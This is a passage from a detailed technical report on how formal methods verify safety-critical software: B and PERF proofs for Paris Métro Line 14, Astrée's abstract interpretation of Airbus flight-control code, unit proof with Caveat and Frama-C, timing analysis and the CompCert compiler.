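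Alstom also used B for the safety software of its Urbalis 400 system, which now runs on more than 100 lines. Both companies reuse their models from one metro to the next, as Lecomte and colleagues point out, so they can spread the cost of the proof over many contracts.

### Proving software that was not written in B

When RATP began to modernise its older lines in the early 2000s, it could no longer require bidders to use B. Only Alstom and Siemens used the method, and European procurement law required fair competition. The new tenders therefore asked for B or another method with an equivalent capacity for proof, and bidders had to demonstrate the equivalence. Some suppliers offered software developed with graphical modelling tools that generated code without proving anything about it.

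RATP responded by supplying the proof tools itself. It worked with the Swedish company Prover Technology to develop a toolkit that could prove properties of such software without changing how the supplier worked. Ansaldo used it for the trackside computer of line 3, and Thales used it for the interlockings of lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. An interlocking is the system that sets points and signals and prevents conflicting routes. RATP had tried modelling interlocking principles in B, but the notation was too unfamiliar to signalling engineers.

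From 2010, RATP also ran its own proofs on suppliers' software, using an approach it calls PERF. A translator turns the supplier's source code or design model into a formal model of its execution. Engineers add the safety requirements and their assumptions about the environment. The proof engine tries to show that the first k cycles are safe, for some number k, and that any k safe cycles in a row are followed by another safe one. Together these cover every cycle the program runs. If the attempt fails, the engine returns a counterexample for the engineers to examine.

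Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that the normal validation had missed. This is better evidence for proof than Line 14's clean record, because the same software went through both tests and proof. However, he does not say how many bugs there were, and RATP was assessing its own method. The first use of PERF on a project cost about as much as conventional validation, but later changes to the software were much cheaper to check. RATP estimates that replacing validation tests with proof reduced the total validation work by about a quarter.

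According to ter Beek and colleagues, the operator has used a newer prover since 2024 on a family of interlockings built from relays instead of software.

### From programs to data and whole systems

A proved program with wrong data about the track can still cause a collision. Until the early 2000s, people checked such data by hand. They might have to compare 100,000 items with 1,000 rules while the track plans kept changing, and Lecomte and colleagues say this usually took more than six months. Engineers now write the rules in B's mathematical notation, and a tool then checks the data in minutes. In an early trial at Siemens, colleagues deliberately corrupted a set of data, and the tool found four errors instead of the three they expected.

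The specification can be wrong too, as the 400 criticisms of Météor's specifications showed. Event-B, an extension of B, addresses part of this problem by modelling the whole system, including trains, track equipment and operating procedures. The engineers now also ask whether a program's requirements are enough to keep the trains apart, as well as whether the program meets them.

The trackside software of Alstom's Urbalis 400 had been proved with classical B to meet its specification. But that specification concerned the train positions that the software calculated, and collisions depend on where the trains really are. ClearSy, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf built Event-B models to connect the calculated positions to the real ones.

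For New York's Flushing Line, ClearSy proved at system level that trains could not collide, exceed their speed limits or run over unlocked points, given certain assumptions about the equipment. The assumptions were also useful, because the engineers could pass them on to the people responsible for each subsystem. A second New York project reused many of the models and took about half the effort.

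RATP had a more commercial reason to try the same approach. Its Octys system lets RATP combine trackside and onboard equipment from different manufacturers, who all had to respect the same safety constraints. Some of these constraints rested only on expert review, because the suppliers would not disclose their full justification to competitors, and a future supplier might misread them. In 2016 RATP therefore started a project to derive the constraints formally from a model of the whole system.

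### What controls Line 14 today

The original Météor software no longer runs the line. RATP kept the 1990s automation when it extended Line 14 again in 2020 (Leroy, 2025, *Gérer un projet par les risques*), though Siemens already had a contract to replace it. Its replacement, Trainguard MT CBTC, entered passenger service on 26 February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*. Further extensions in June 2024 doubled the line's length to 28 kilometres. It now carries more than 800,000 passengers a day, with a train every 85 seconds at peak times.

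ClearSy announced in the same month that the software originally developed with B was still protecting the line. This cannot be true of the 1998 program, since both Siemens Mobility (2024) and RATP Group state that a new system has replaced it. The new software may well have been developed with B too. Dolle wrote in 2007 that Siemens used B for all the safety software in its automatic pilots, and Trainguard MT CBTC was already Siemens's main product at the time. Siemens did not mention how it developed the software in its announcements about the new Line 14.

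The original system served for a little over 25 years, and no safety fault in its proved software has become public. Dolle in 2007, Bonvoisin in 2016 and Lecomte and colleagues in 2020 all reported no such fault, though all of them worked for organisations that had built the software, bought it or supplied the tools. The line has had serious disruptions. *Etude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques*, a study by STRMTG, the French safety authority for urban rail, lists it among the Paris lines with mass evacuations between 2016 and 2023. But the study does not attribute these evacuations to software, and evacuations can also result from a power failure or a blocked door.

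## How does Airbus show that flight-control code has no run-time errors?

Airbus engineers run a static analyser, Astrée, on existing C code for flight-control software, whereas Matra's engineers developed the Line 14 program and its proof together. Astrée tries to prove that no execution of the flight-control program can cause a run-time error, such as a division by zero, an overflow or an access outside an array.

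Run-time errors are dangerous in C partly because the language often doesn't define what happens afterwards. In *Astrée* (2007), Delmas and Souyris of Airbus describe a program that writes to position i of a four-element array when i can be as large as 10. Writing past the end of the array overwrites other data. It may set an unrelated variable x to 0, so that a later calculation of 1/x fails even though that line is correct.

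This kind of proof doesn't need a formal specification, because the definition of C already determines which operations are errors. But it covers less than a proof in B, since a program without run-time errors can still move the rudder the wrong way.

A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée in November 2001. It included Patrick and Radhia Cousot, who had set out the theory of abstract interpretation in the 1970s.

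### A narrow family of programs

The group designed its tool for programs that control physical systems in fixed cycles, rather than trying to make it work well on every C program. Control engineers draw such a program as a block diagram of sums, delays and filters, and a generator turns most of the diagram into C. The result is an endless loop that makes one pass per clock tick, like the one in Météor's safety program.

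*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007, first presented in 2003) lists further restrictions that make the analysis easier. The programs never request memory while running, so the set of variables is fixed. No function calls itself, directly or through others, so the analyser can re-analyse a function's body at every call and still be sure to finish. The programs use pointers only to pass variables to functions, which limits what an assignment can change.

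Users also supply facts about the world outside the program, mainly a range for each sensor input and a maximum number of cycles. In Airbus's trial the maximum was 3.6 million cycles, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds per cycle. Without a limit, a counter that can go up by one each cycle would eventually overflow, and the analyser would have to report it. A counter that starts at 0 never exceeds 3.6 million under Airbus's limit, far below the 2.1 billion that a signed 32-bit integer can hold.

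The programs were still hard to analyse. The main one that Blanchet and colleagues studied had about 10,000 global variables, and leaving out any part of the program would have caused false alarms.

### From ranges to a loop invariant

Astrée goes through a program much like an ordinary interpreter, but it calculates with sets of possible values. The simplest sets are intervals, the ranges used in the binary search example.

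At an if-statement, the analyser follows both branches, keeping only the values that satisfy each branch's condition. It then merges the results into the smallest interval that covers both. Merging loses information. If one branch sets y to −1 and the other sets it to 1, the merged interval runs from −1 to 1 and includes 0, so a later division by y causes a false alarm. The analyser can avoid this by delaying the merge, but then it must analyse the following code once for each branch.

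Loops are the hardest part, because the analyser cannot follow millions of cycles one by one. It needs an invariant, here a range that x never leaves. Suppose x starts at 5 and every cycle computes

x := 0.9x + 35

The value is 39.5 after one cycle and 70.55 after two, and it approaches 350 without reaching it. To find a range quickly, the analyser uses widening, which deliberately overshoots when a bound keeps growing. The crudest form of widening replaces the growing bound with infinity, so the analyser then has to warn of an overflow.

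Astrée instead raises the upper bound through a series of thresholds. If the thresholds are 100, 1,000 and 10,000, it first raises the bound from 39.5 to 100. This bound fails because another cycle could take x from 100 to 125. Astrée then tries 1,000, which holds because another cycle takes 1,000 to 935. Any x between 5 and 1,000 therefore stays in that range, and x starts at 5, so it never leaves. One more pass lowers the upper bound to 935. This is well above the true limit of 350, but it is low enough to rule out an overflow.

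The same approach works for every assignment of the form x := αx + β with 0 ≤ α < 1. The value of x stays between −M and M if M is at least as large as both |β| / (1 − α) and the absolute value of x at the start. Nobody has to calculate the smallest such M, because any larger threshold also works.

Astrée issues no warnings while it searches for the invariant, because its ranges are still provisional. Once it has the invariant, it goes through the loop body one last time, checking every operation against the final ranges and raising any alarms. If there are none, the program has no run-time errors for any inputs within the declared ranges.

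Engineers using B write the invariants themselves, whereas Astrée finds them with at most some hints from the user. Astrée can therefore handle large programs whose developers never planned for a proof.

### A filter that intervals cannot bound

Intervals fail on digital filters, which flight-control programs use heavily to process signals. A second-order filter calculates each output from the two previous ones and a term t that depends on the input:

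X' = aX − bY + t

X is the latest output and Y the one before it. At the end of the cycle, Y takes the value of X and X takes the value of X'. Let a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and |t| ≤ 1, and let the filter start at zero.

Interval arithmetic treats X and Y as unrelated, so it allows for the largest X together with the most negative Y. If both lie between −M and M, the new bound is 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, or 2.2M + 1. This always exceeds M, so interval arithmetic cannot confirm any threshold as a bound. The computed bound grows each cycle, from 1 to 2.5, 5.45, 10.9 and 21.2. After about 140 cycles it passes 3.4 × 10^38, the largest single-precision number, and the tool has to warn of an overflow.

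The real filter never gets anywhere near that value. X and Y are successive outputs, and the filter cannot swing from one extreme to the other in a single cycle. An ellipse expresses this relation:

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

Let q stand for the left-hand side. If t is 0, substituting the new values gives exactly b times the old q, so √q shrinks by a factor of √0.7, or about 0.837. A non-zero t can add at most 1 to √q. If √q was at most r before the cycle, it is therefore at most 0.837r + 1 afterwards. This is no larger than r as long as

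r ≥ 1 / (1 − √0.7) ≈ 6.12

Squaring gives k ≥ (1 / (1 − √b))², or about 37.5. A state inside this ellipse stays inside it forever. Blanchet and colleagues prove this result for any filter with 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, and both conditions hold here.

The ellipse also limits the size of X alone. For a given X, q is smallest when Y = aX/(2b), where it equals (1 − a²/(4b))X², or about 0.196X². Since q cannot exceed 37.5, |X| is at most about 13.8. The worst possible sequence of inputs would drive X to a little over 9, so this limit is about 50% too high, but it is still far enough below 10^38 to rule out an overflow.

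This algebra assumes real numbers, but computers round their results. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives a short C program that shows how large the error can be. The program adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same number, and prints the difference between the two results. It should print 2 but prints 134,217,728. Astrée therefore enlarges the ellipse to allow for rounding in every operation.

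The designers found this ellipse by reading the code where the analysis gave no information about a variable, recognising the filter, and working out by hand which relation it preserved. They then built an abstract domain for that relation. An abstract domain is a kind of fact that the analyser can represent, together with rules for updating such facts as the program runs. Astrée could then find the right ellipse for other filters that nobody had inspected.

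### Why a 5% alarm rate was too high

Compilers use similar analyses to remove unnecessary checks. If an analysis leaves 5% of the checks undecided, the compiler keeps them and the program runs a little slower. In verification, however, a person has to examine each undecided case. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% rate of false alarms in a program of a few hundred thousand lines would mean several person-years of manual proof. A program with 100,000 operations that might fail would produce 5,000 false alarms at that rate, and still 1,000 at a rate of 1%.

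Engineers have to examine every alarm, because one error can hide another. After warning of an error with undefined consequences, Astrée analyses only the executions in which that error did not happen. Suppose x may be 0 and the program calculates 1/x twice. Astrée reports only the first division, because it then considers only executions in which x is not 0. An engineer who wrongly dismisses that alarm will get no warning about the second division.

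The designers therefore aimed for almost no false alarms. They started with a 132,000-line C program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that the alarms were false. Their earlier prototype raised 1,200 alarms on this program. They traced sample alarms back to their causes and improved the analyser each time. One improvement often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because a range that is too wide early in the program makes later ranges too wide.

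Besides the ellipses, they used octagons, which record relations such as x − y ≤ c between two variables. One such relation is low ≤ high in the binary search, which separate ranges could not express. They also added decision trees to connect Boolean variables with numbers. Generated code often stores the result of a test such as x = 0 in a Boolean and uses it much later to decide whether to divide by x. An analyser that doesn't record this connection warns of a division by zero.

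Tracking such relations takes a lot of computing time. For octagons, the time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so tracking 10,000 variables together was infeasible. Astrée instead puts variables that interact into small groups. In the main program it formed 2,600 groups, averaging four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result, and later runs could skip the rest. For the decision trees, groups with as many as 36 Booleans made the analysis far too slow, so the designers limited each group to three.

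These changes reduced the 1,200 false alarms to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program. A full analysis took an hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time. The invariant for the main loop, which engineers would otherwise have had to write by hand, filled a 4.5-megabyte text file and included 1,900 ellipses.

According to the École Normale Supérieure, Astrée automatically proved in November 2003 that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380's software, shortly before that aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

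### Airbus's own trial

The designers had shown that specialists could eliminate the false alarms. Delmas and Souyris wanted to know whether Airbus's engineers could do the same. They chose a control program of about 200,000 lines after preprocessing, with over 10,000 global variables. Each analysis took about six hours.

The first run produced 467 alarms. An engineer could investigate an alarm by writing the computed range beside each signal on the block diagram and tracing back to where the range suddenly grew. Many alarms led to a small routine called SYNC, which moves gradually from one signal to another when a switch changes. In one place, its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée's range for its output ran from −1 million to 1.4 million. A second SYNC further along widened that to the full range of single-precision numbers.

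Airbus had no setting that would fix this, so it sent a reduced example to Astrée's developers. They found that the analyser was widening too often for this routine and delivered a new version with an option to widen less often. Airbus set it to widen half as often, which removed all the SYNC alarms and left 327 others.

Many of these alarms came from a function that interpolates between neighbouring entries in a table. It divides by the difference between the two entries. In the case Airbus examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, so the division was safe. But Astrée had merged all the possible table positions, so its analysis included a case where both entries were the same one and their difference was 0. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each position separately and merge the results afterwards. This removed the alarms in the function and many more in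 code that used its results, leaving 11.

Delmas and Souyris called one of the 11 "obviously not a false alarm". The program checked that two hardware inputs were each at least 25 and then divided by their sum. But it read the inputs again for the division, and by then they could have changed to 0. A test would reveal the error only if both inputs changed in the brief interval between the check and the division.

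Souyris and Delmas's *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* describes another genuine alarm from the same trial. The program stored the constant 3,090,427,953 in a signed 32-bit integer, which cannot hold a number that large. Most compilers produce the result the programmer intended, but the C standard doesn't require them to.

Delmas and Souyris report that a non-expert user from industry reduced the alarms to zero. The other paper reports only that false alarms fell to zero. The difference matters because adjusting a sound analyser cannot remove a genuine alarm, so someone has to correct the code or justify an assumption that rules the error out. Neither paper explains which of these Airbus did, or how it dealt with the rest of the last 11 alarms.

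The result also depends on assumptions that users supply. Airbus replaced the sine and cosine functions with stand-ins that could return any value between −1 and 1, and told Astrée to accept those limits without proof. The limits are safe if the real functions are correct. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010), in *Astrée*, explain that the tool lists all such assumptions in its report. An engineer can then check whether they still hold when the aircraft or its equipment changes.

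### Why specialisation tied Airbus to the toolmaker

Airbus needed help from Astrée's developers to remove the SYNC alarms. It needed their help again with a second program, which converted data between formats and was at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was built to analyse. The engineers fully understood one false alarm and gave the analyser the right hint, but the alarm remained until the developers improved how intervals and octagons exchange information.

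Delmas and Souyris concluded that a specialised analyser requires a "one-to-one customer-supplier relationship", which a company does not expect when it buys an ordinary compiler. The customer has to reveal how its programs are built and provide representative examples. The supplier has to be ready to extend the tool whenever a change to the programs brings the false alarms back.

This was awkward for a university-built tool, because an aircraft maker needs support for decades. The German company AbsInt began selling and developing Astrée under licence in 2009. Kästner and colleagues, who include AbsInt staff and Astrée's original designers, say that users rarely have to change the settings as a program evolves. Their claim is more optimistic than Airbus's warning, but both can be true if most changes stay within the same family of programs.

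### Programs with several tasks

Airbus designs flight-control programs to run as a single sequence of steps, partly to make verification easier. Less critical software, such as the programs behind cockpit displays, often has many tasks that share memory and interrupt one another. The original Astrée was not sound for such programs, but an extension called AstréeA is. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) describes how Airbus tried it.

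AstréeA analyses each task separately instead of going through every order in which the tasks' steps could occur. It first analyses each task as if it ran alone and records which values the task writes to shared variables. Then it analyses each task again, this time assuming that the shared variables may also hold values written by other tasks. This may lead a task to write new values, so the analyser repeats the process until no new values appear. Widening ensures that this happens within a limited number of rounds.

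The first program had 15 tasks and 2.1 million lines of C, most of it generated. It collected data from around the aircraft and displayed summaries in the cockpit. Early experiments gave more than 12,000 alarms. The researchers then specialised the analyser, as they had done for flight control. For example, one task measured elapsed time by subtracting an earlier clock reading from the current one, while other tasks updated the clock. Because the analyser tracked only a range for the clock's value, it could not rule out time running backwards. A new abstract domain recorded that the other tasks only moved the clock forwards. This and other changes reduced the alarms to 1,095, and a run took 24 hours.

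Airbus engineers then analysed two versions of a similar program for another aircraft. They reused much of the earlier work but did less to specialise Astrée for the new code. Astrée reported 8,573 alarms for one version and 10,735 for the other, and each run took more than six days. All three programs were about the same size, so the difference from the first program suggests that much of Astrée's precision comes from specialising it for particular code.

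Miné and Delmas considered one alarm per 500 lines of handwritten code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code acceptable for complex, less critical software, so they did not aim for zero alarms. They described this target as almost reached, but in their best case 0.8% of the handwritten lines, or one in 125, still had alarms.

The results also depended on new assumptions. The programs call an operating system, which the researchers replaced with a handwritten model of 66 system functions. If the model omits something the real system can do, the analysis may miss an error. AstréeA also assumed a single processor core that always runs the highest-priority ready task. Miné notes in *AstréeA* that the programs themselves rely on such scheduler properties to work correctly.

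AbsInt's Astrée can now also analyse concurrent programs. Miné (2016) reports experiments with it on industrial avionics software, and Kästner (2017) describes its use on car software.

### Where Astrée is used now

By 2015, Airbus was running Astrée on level A programs of up to 650,000 lines, according to Miné and Delmas. Airbus had not yet claimed certification credit for the results, but planned to do so to reduce manual code reviews. It first had to complete tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool can be trusted for its task.

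Astrée is also used outside aviation. Bosch adopted it for car steering software, and Framatome uses it for nuclear reactor control, according to AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*. In 2008 the European Space Agency had a C version of the software that docked a cargo spacecraft with the International Space Station checked with Astrée. *Building Scalable Safety Solutions for Embedded Systems* (Kästner, Mosman and Stewart, 2025) reports that the American company New Eagle was offering Astrée, together with analysers for memory use and timing, to developers who program its vehicle control units.

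AbsInt is still working on the problems that Airbus met in its trial. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker Release 25.04* (2025) lets users add their own widening thresholds for particular variables and improves the precision of octagons in loops. It also mentions tasks running on different processor cores, which AstréeA could not handle in 2015. In 2026 the company announced that the CompCert compiler had been qualified for a computer on ATR's regional airliners, which helps to extend results about C code to the machine code that runs.

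Astrée has accepted C++ programs as well as C programs since 2020, but the C++ programs must follow the same restrictions. AbsInt warns that heavy use of C++'s more dynamic features can make the analysis slow and its results unsatisfactory. For less critical C++ code that does not follow the restrictions, AbsInt recommends a simpler tool that only checks coding rules.

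## How does Airbus prove functions, timing and compilation?

Airbus uses unit proof to check that a function computes the right result, which Astrée does not do. Unit proof replaces unit tests with a proof that the function meets its low-level requirements. Airbus writes these requirements separately for each C function, so an engineer can prove one function without analysing the whole program. Other tools bound the program's running time, memory use and rounding errors, and a verified compiler ensures that results proved for the C code also hold for the machine code.

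### From unit tests to unit proof

In the 1990s, engineers at Aérospatiale Matra Airbus, as the French part of the company was then called, tried Caveat, a proof tool for C programs from the French atomic energy commission, CEA. Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues explain in *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (1999) that they wanted a tool that ordinary developers could use. It also had to replace the most expensive tests, because adding proofs to those tests would save nothing.

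Caveat is a deductive proof tool. The engineer writes the pre- and postconditions, and Caveat computes the proof obligations and tries to prove them. When a proof fails, Caveat displays the part of the formula it could not prove. If the code is wrong, the engineer can use this remaining formula to find inputs that trigger the error. If the prover is too weak to prove correct code, the engineer finishes the proof interactively.

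In one trial, Caveat proved that at least one of a function's ten on/off outputs was always on, whatever the values of its 32 inputs. If the inputs are also on/off signals, they have about 4.3 billion combinations, not counting what the function remembers from earlier cycles. In another trial, Caveat proved 20 properties of the checks that an on-board computer makes before loading new software, including that it rejects any file whose name is longer than 49 characters. The engineers estimated that, for code of this kind, proof took about 20% less time than testing.

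Caveat could not handle recursion, pointers to functions, or two names for the same memory location. This mattered little, because the coding rules for critical software already restricted these features. The loops were also simple, and most just filled an array or searched through one. As with Astrée, the tool succeeded partly because the programs were unusually easy to analyse.

Airbus has used unit proof in production since 2002. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes its introduction on a critical application for the A380, which changed only the design phase and the unit checks in the development cycle. Airbus later used the proof tool Caveat for the A350 and the A400M military transport as well.

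### Proving a function from a real driver

In 2018 Airbus published a small example from a real driver for direct memory access, a technique in which hardware copies blocks of memory without occupying the processor. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give the contract, the code and the proof set-up for a function that reports how a transfer is going. The function reads a status register in which two bits matter. The busy bit is 1 while a transfer is running, and the error bit is 1 if the hardware has detected a programming error. The contract defines three behaviours:

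| Behaviour | Busy bit | Error bit | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 1 | 0 or 1 | BUSY |
| Error | 0 | 1 | ERROR |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | OK |

Each of the four possible combinations of the two bits belongs to exactly one row. The proof tool checks that the behaviours cover every case. Without this check, an engineer could forget the last row, and a function that returned nonsense after a successful transfer would still satisfy the contract.

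Here is the code with shortened names:

```
result = OK;
status = channel->SR;
if (status & 0x04)
    result = BUSY;
else if (status & 0x10)
    result = ERROR;
return result;
```

The number 0x04 selects the busy bit and 0x10 selects the error bit. For the busy behaviour, the postcondition is result = BUSY. The code has three paths, and working backwards along each of them gives a formula to prove:

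- if the busy bit is 1, then BUSY = BUSY
- if the busy bit is 0 and the error bit is 1, then ERROR = BUSY
- if both bits are 0, then OK = BUSY

The first formula is true. The other two also hold, even though their equations are false, because the program only takes those paths when the busy bit is 0, and the busy behaviour assumes that it is 1. Each of the other two behaviours likewise matches one path and rules out the rest.

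If the programmer had checked the error bit first, the function would return ERROR when both bits were set, although the contract requires BUSY. A tester might try the function with only the busy bit set, with only the error bit set, and with neither, and all three tests would pass. The proof of the busy behaviour would fail because it also has to cover the case where both bits are set.

The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once. Hardware can change the register at any time, so a function that read it twice might combine the busy bit from one moment with the error bit from another. Ordinary postconditions only compare the state before and after a function runs, so they cannot count reads. The tool therefore replaces each read with a call that adds an entry to a list, and the prover has to show that the list has exactly one entry when the function finishes.

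Frama-C, the CEA toolkit that succeeded Caveat, proved this function without human help. For the driver component as a whole, people wrote 22% of the design, code and verification data, and tools generated the rest.

### Replacing Caveat took years

By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete, but it was hard to replace because it proved 96% of Airbus's proof obligations automatically. Correnson (2017) reports in *From 80% to 99%* that WP, Frama-C's proof component, proved fewer than half automatically in its first trials on Airbus code.

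One reason was that irrelevant hypotheses can keep an automatic prover from finding a proof, which is also a difficulty for Atelier B's prover. Correnson's team at CEA added a step that simplifies each formula and removes unneeded hypotheses before the formula goes to the prover.

The team tested WP repeatedly on a set of Airbus modules. In 2012 WP automatically proved between 35% and 100% of the obligations, depending on the module. By 2016 the range was 90% to 100%, and interactive proof brought every module to at least 95%. CEA signed a support contract when Airbus gave the new tool to its development teams in 2017. Airbus had needed the same kind of close cooperation with the developers of Astrée.

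### Time, memory and rounding

The driver function could meet its contract and still return its answer too late. Airbus uses three further tools based on abstract interpretation for properties that function contracts do not cover:

| Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| aiT | Executable program, with hints about loops and addresses | Upper bound on each task's execution time |
| StackAnalyzer | Executable program | Upper bound on each task's stack memory |
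| Fluctuat | Usually C source code | Ranges for floating-point results and their rounding errors |

aiT and StackAnalyzer examine the executable program because the C source does not determine how much time or memory a program needs. The addition x = a + b has no fixed duration. The compiler chooses the machine instructions, and fetching *a* takes longer if it is not already in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The compiler also decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers and which to put on the stack, the memory that holds the local data of active functions. Airbus fixes the size of each task's stack when it builds the program, so it needs to know the maximum in advance.

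Airbus used to estimate execution time by adding up the worst times of short pieces of code. This stopped working when processors became more complex, with caches and several instructions in progress at once. aiT therefore contains a detailed model of the processor, which Airbus helped AbsInt build. Its estimate is never below the true worst-case time but can be well above it, in which case Airbus wastes some processor time.

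Sometimes aiT needs help to find a useful bound. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, describes a program that converts a floating-point number to an integer and uses the result as a position in a table. aiT could not analyse the floating-point calculation, so it had to assume the program might read any address in memory. This made the bound far too high or prevented aiT from finding one. A hint that the position lies between 0 and 9, for example, solves the problem, provided the hint is true.

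Fluctuat measures rounding errors, which Astrée only allows for. It computes how far each result can be from the exact value and shows which operations contribute most to the difference. Airbus has used it on libraries of basic operations and on short chains of calculations, where engineers previously had to analyse the rounding by hand.

The tools also check one another's assumptions. To make proofs easier, Frama-C assumes that pointers are valid and that calculations do not overflow, and Astrée checks both assumptions on the complete program. Fluctuat can show that rounding errors are small enough for a proof to treat floating-point numbers as real numbers.

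### Why a source-code proof needs a trustworthy compiler

A unit test runs the compiled function, so it can reveal a compiler error, whereas a unit proof covers only the C code. If the compiler translated 0x04 in the driver function as 0x40, the proof would still be correct, but the aircraft would run a function that checks the wrong bit.

Airbus traditionally protected against compiler errors by turning off the compiler's optimisations. Most flight-control code is built from a limited set of symbols, such as additions and filters. Without optimisation, the compiler translates each symbol into one of a few known patterns of machine code. Engineers test these patterns once and then check automatically that every translated symbol matches one of them.

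The resulting code is slow. To add two numbers, the program loads both from memory, adds them and stores the sum, even if the next symbol uses the sum immediately. An optimising compiler can keep all three values in registers, so that only the addition remains of the four instructions.

CompCert is an optimising C compiler from the French research institute Inria. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the compiled program performs the same input and output operations as the source program, in the same order and with the same values.

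Airbus first tried CompCert on about 2,500 files from a prototype close to real flight-control software. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues) reports that the worst-case time calculated by aiT was 12.0% lower with CompCert than with the usual compiler and no optimisation. Turning on all the usual compiler's optimisations lowered the time by 18.4%, so CompCert gave about two-thirds of that improvement and also provided a correctness proof. Most of the gain came from better use of registers. Without that optimisation, the usual compiler's other optimisations lowered the time by only 0.5%.

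The second trial used about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program. The worst-case time fell by an average of 10.6% per task, and the code was 13.8% smaller. The slowest parts of the program improved by only 3.8%, because they often wait for hardware, which no compiler can speed up. Even so, Bedin França and colleagues considered 10.6% a significant gain for flight-control software.

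In both trials, Airbus used its ordinary tools to turn CompCert's assembly code into an executable program and its usual compiler for the handwritten parts of the software, so CompCert's proof did not cover these steps. Optimisation also made the machine-code patterns unpredictable, so Airbus needed new ways to verify them and to place the hints for aiT. CompCert's developers solved the problem of placing hints with annotations that an engineer writes in the C code and the compiler carries through to the right machine instruction.

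By 2018 Airbus was transferring CompCert to its operational projects.

### A process built around formal contracts

These tools had limited effect on Airbus's costs at first. Engineers still wrote most low-level requirements as informal pseudo-code and had to prepare separate inputs for every tool. Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70% of total development cost, and the share was still growing.

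In a new process described in 2018, Airbus engineers write the low-level requirements as contracts in a formal language from the start. A compiler developed at Airbus translates each contract either into the input for a Frama-C proof or into the framework for a unit test, so engineers can switch between the two without rewriting the requirements. They still use tests for assembly code and C code that is hard to prove, such as functions that work on linked lists. For these tests they only need to choose the input values, because the tool derives the expected results from the contract.

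Airbus was using the process on two medium-sized projects at the time. About 90% of the implementation was suitable for unit proof, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. Airbus had no firm productivity measurements yet, but Brahmi and colleagues were "very confident" of a 50% productivity gain in design and unit verification.

Airbus had originally aimed to cut the cost of this work by 75% but had not met that target. The size of the shortfall is unclear because Brahmi and colleagues do not define the 50% gain. It could mean that engineers produce 50% more in the same time, which cuts the cost by a third, or that they do the same work in half the time, which cuts it by half.

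Later figures come from slides that Souyris presented in January 2020. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 60 developers had used the process on three new products over two years. Engineers had proved 98.5% of the products' 3,315 C functions and tested the rest. About 10% of the functions needed handwritten loop invariants, and 2.3% needed some interactive proof.

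The products also included 230 assembly routines, which unit proof cannot handle. With these included, proof covered about 92% of all routines, close to the 2018 estimate. This is strong evidence that the method works on ordinary projects and not only on examples chosen by its supporters.

According to the slides, the projects kept to their schedules and Airbus had seen the benefits it expected, but the slides give no cost figures. They also report that the certification authority had accepted the development and verification plans, and that Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software developed in-house. Airbus had two years of experience by then and could have gone back to unit tests.

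The process also had problems. Each developer needed 12 days of training, and some disliked having to learn another language just to write loop invariants. Developers sometimes wrote the code before the contract, which risks a contract that merely copies the code.

### What unit proof leaves to integration tests

A unit proof does not account for what the called functions really do. Suppose one function returns a speed in knots and another calls it, expecting metres per second. Each function can meet its own contract, but together they compute the wrong result. Souyris and colleagues call such mistakes "design bugs" and say that unit proof does not detect them.

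In 2009 Airbus was working on integration proof, which would treat a function together with all the functions it calls. It kept these groups smaller than a whole program so that most proofs would remain automatic. It acknowledged that no cost-effective technique could prove complete avionics programs against their high-level requirements. The 2018 process did not change this. People still reviewed the contracts against the high-level requirements, and engineers still ran integration tests.

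B requires a proof that every caller meets a function's preconditions, but in Airbus's 2018 process people still had to review some preconditions by hand. By 2020 Airbus was using Astrée to help check them.

Airbus would need integration tests even if it could prove a complete program. It often develops new flight-control hardware along with the software, and running the software on that hardware reveals hardware defects that no proof about the software could.

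### Model checking the flight-control design

Airbus also tried to find errors before any code existed. The block diagrams behind its flight-control code are drawn in SCADE, a graphical language with precisely defined semantics, so a model checker can examine them directly.

Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues illustrate this in *Model Checking Flight Control Systems* with an invented air-brake controller that must never order the brake to extend and retract at the same time. The engineer tells the model checker to assume that the pilot's lever cannot be in both positions at once. The tool finds a two-step counterexample. The pilot orders the brake to extend, then orders it to retract before it is fully extended. The controller issues the retract order but cancels the extend order only when the brake reaches full extension, so both orders are active.

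Real designs were harder for the model checker. In twelve experiments on a flight-control computer for the A340, it completed eight analyses and failed on four. Three of the failures involved non-linear calculations, such as multiplying two variables. The fourth involved several processors running without a common clock, which greatly increases the number of possible behaviours. Three other experiments with several processors succeeded, but only because the engineers had simplified the timing.

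A larger study compared model checking with simulator tests on 135 detailed requirements for the A400M. Model checking took two to three times as long and was no better at finding errors. Bochot and colleagues suggest that the requirements were too similar to the design to reveal many mistakes in it.

The most successful trial used a high-level safety requirement for the A380's ground spoilers. These wing panels reduce lift after landing so that the wheels can brake effectively, and they must not extend during flight. An early version of the design had a flaw that simulator tests missed but laboratory tests later found. The model checker found the same flaw and a second scenario that led to it. Because the engineers already knew about the flaw, this is weaker evidence than finding an unknown error would have been.

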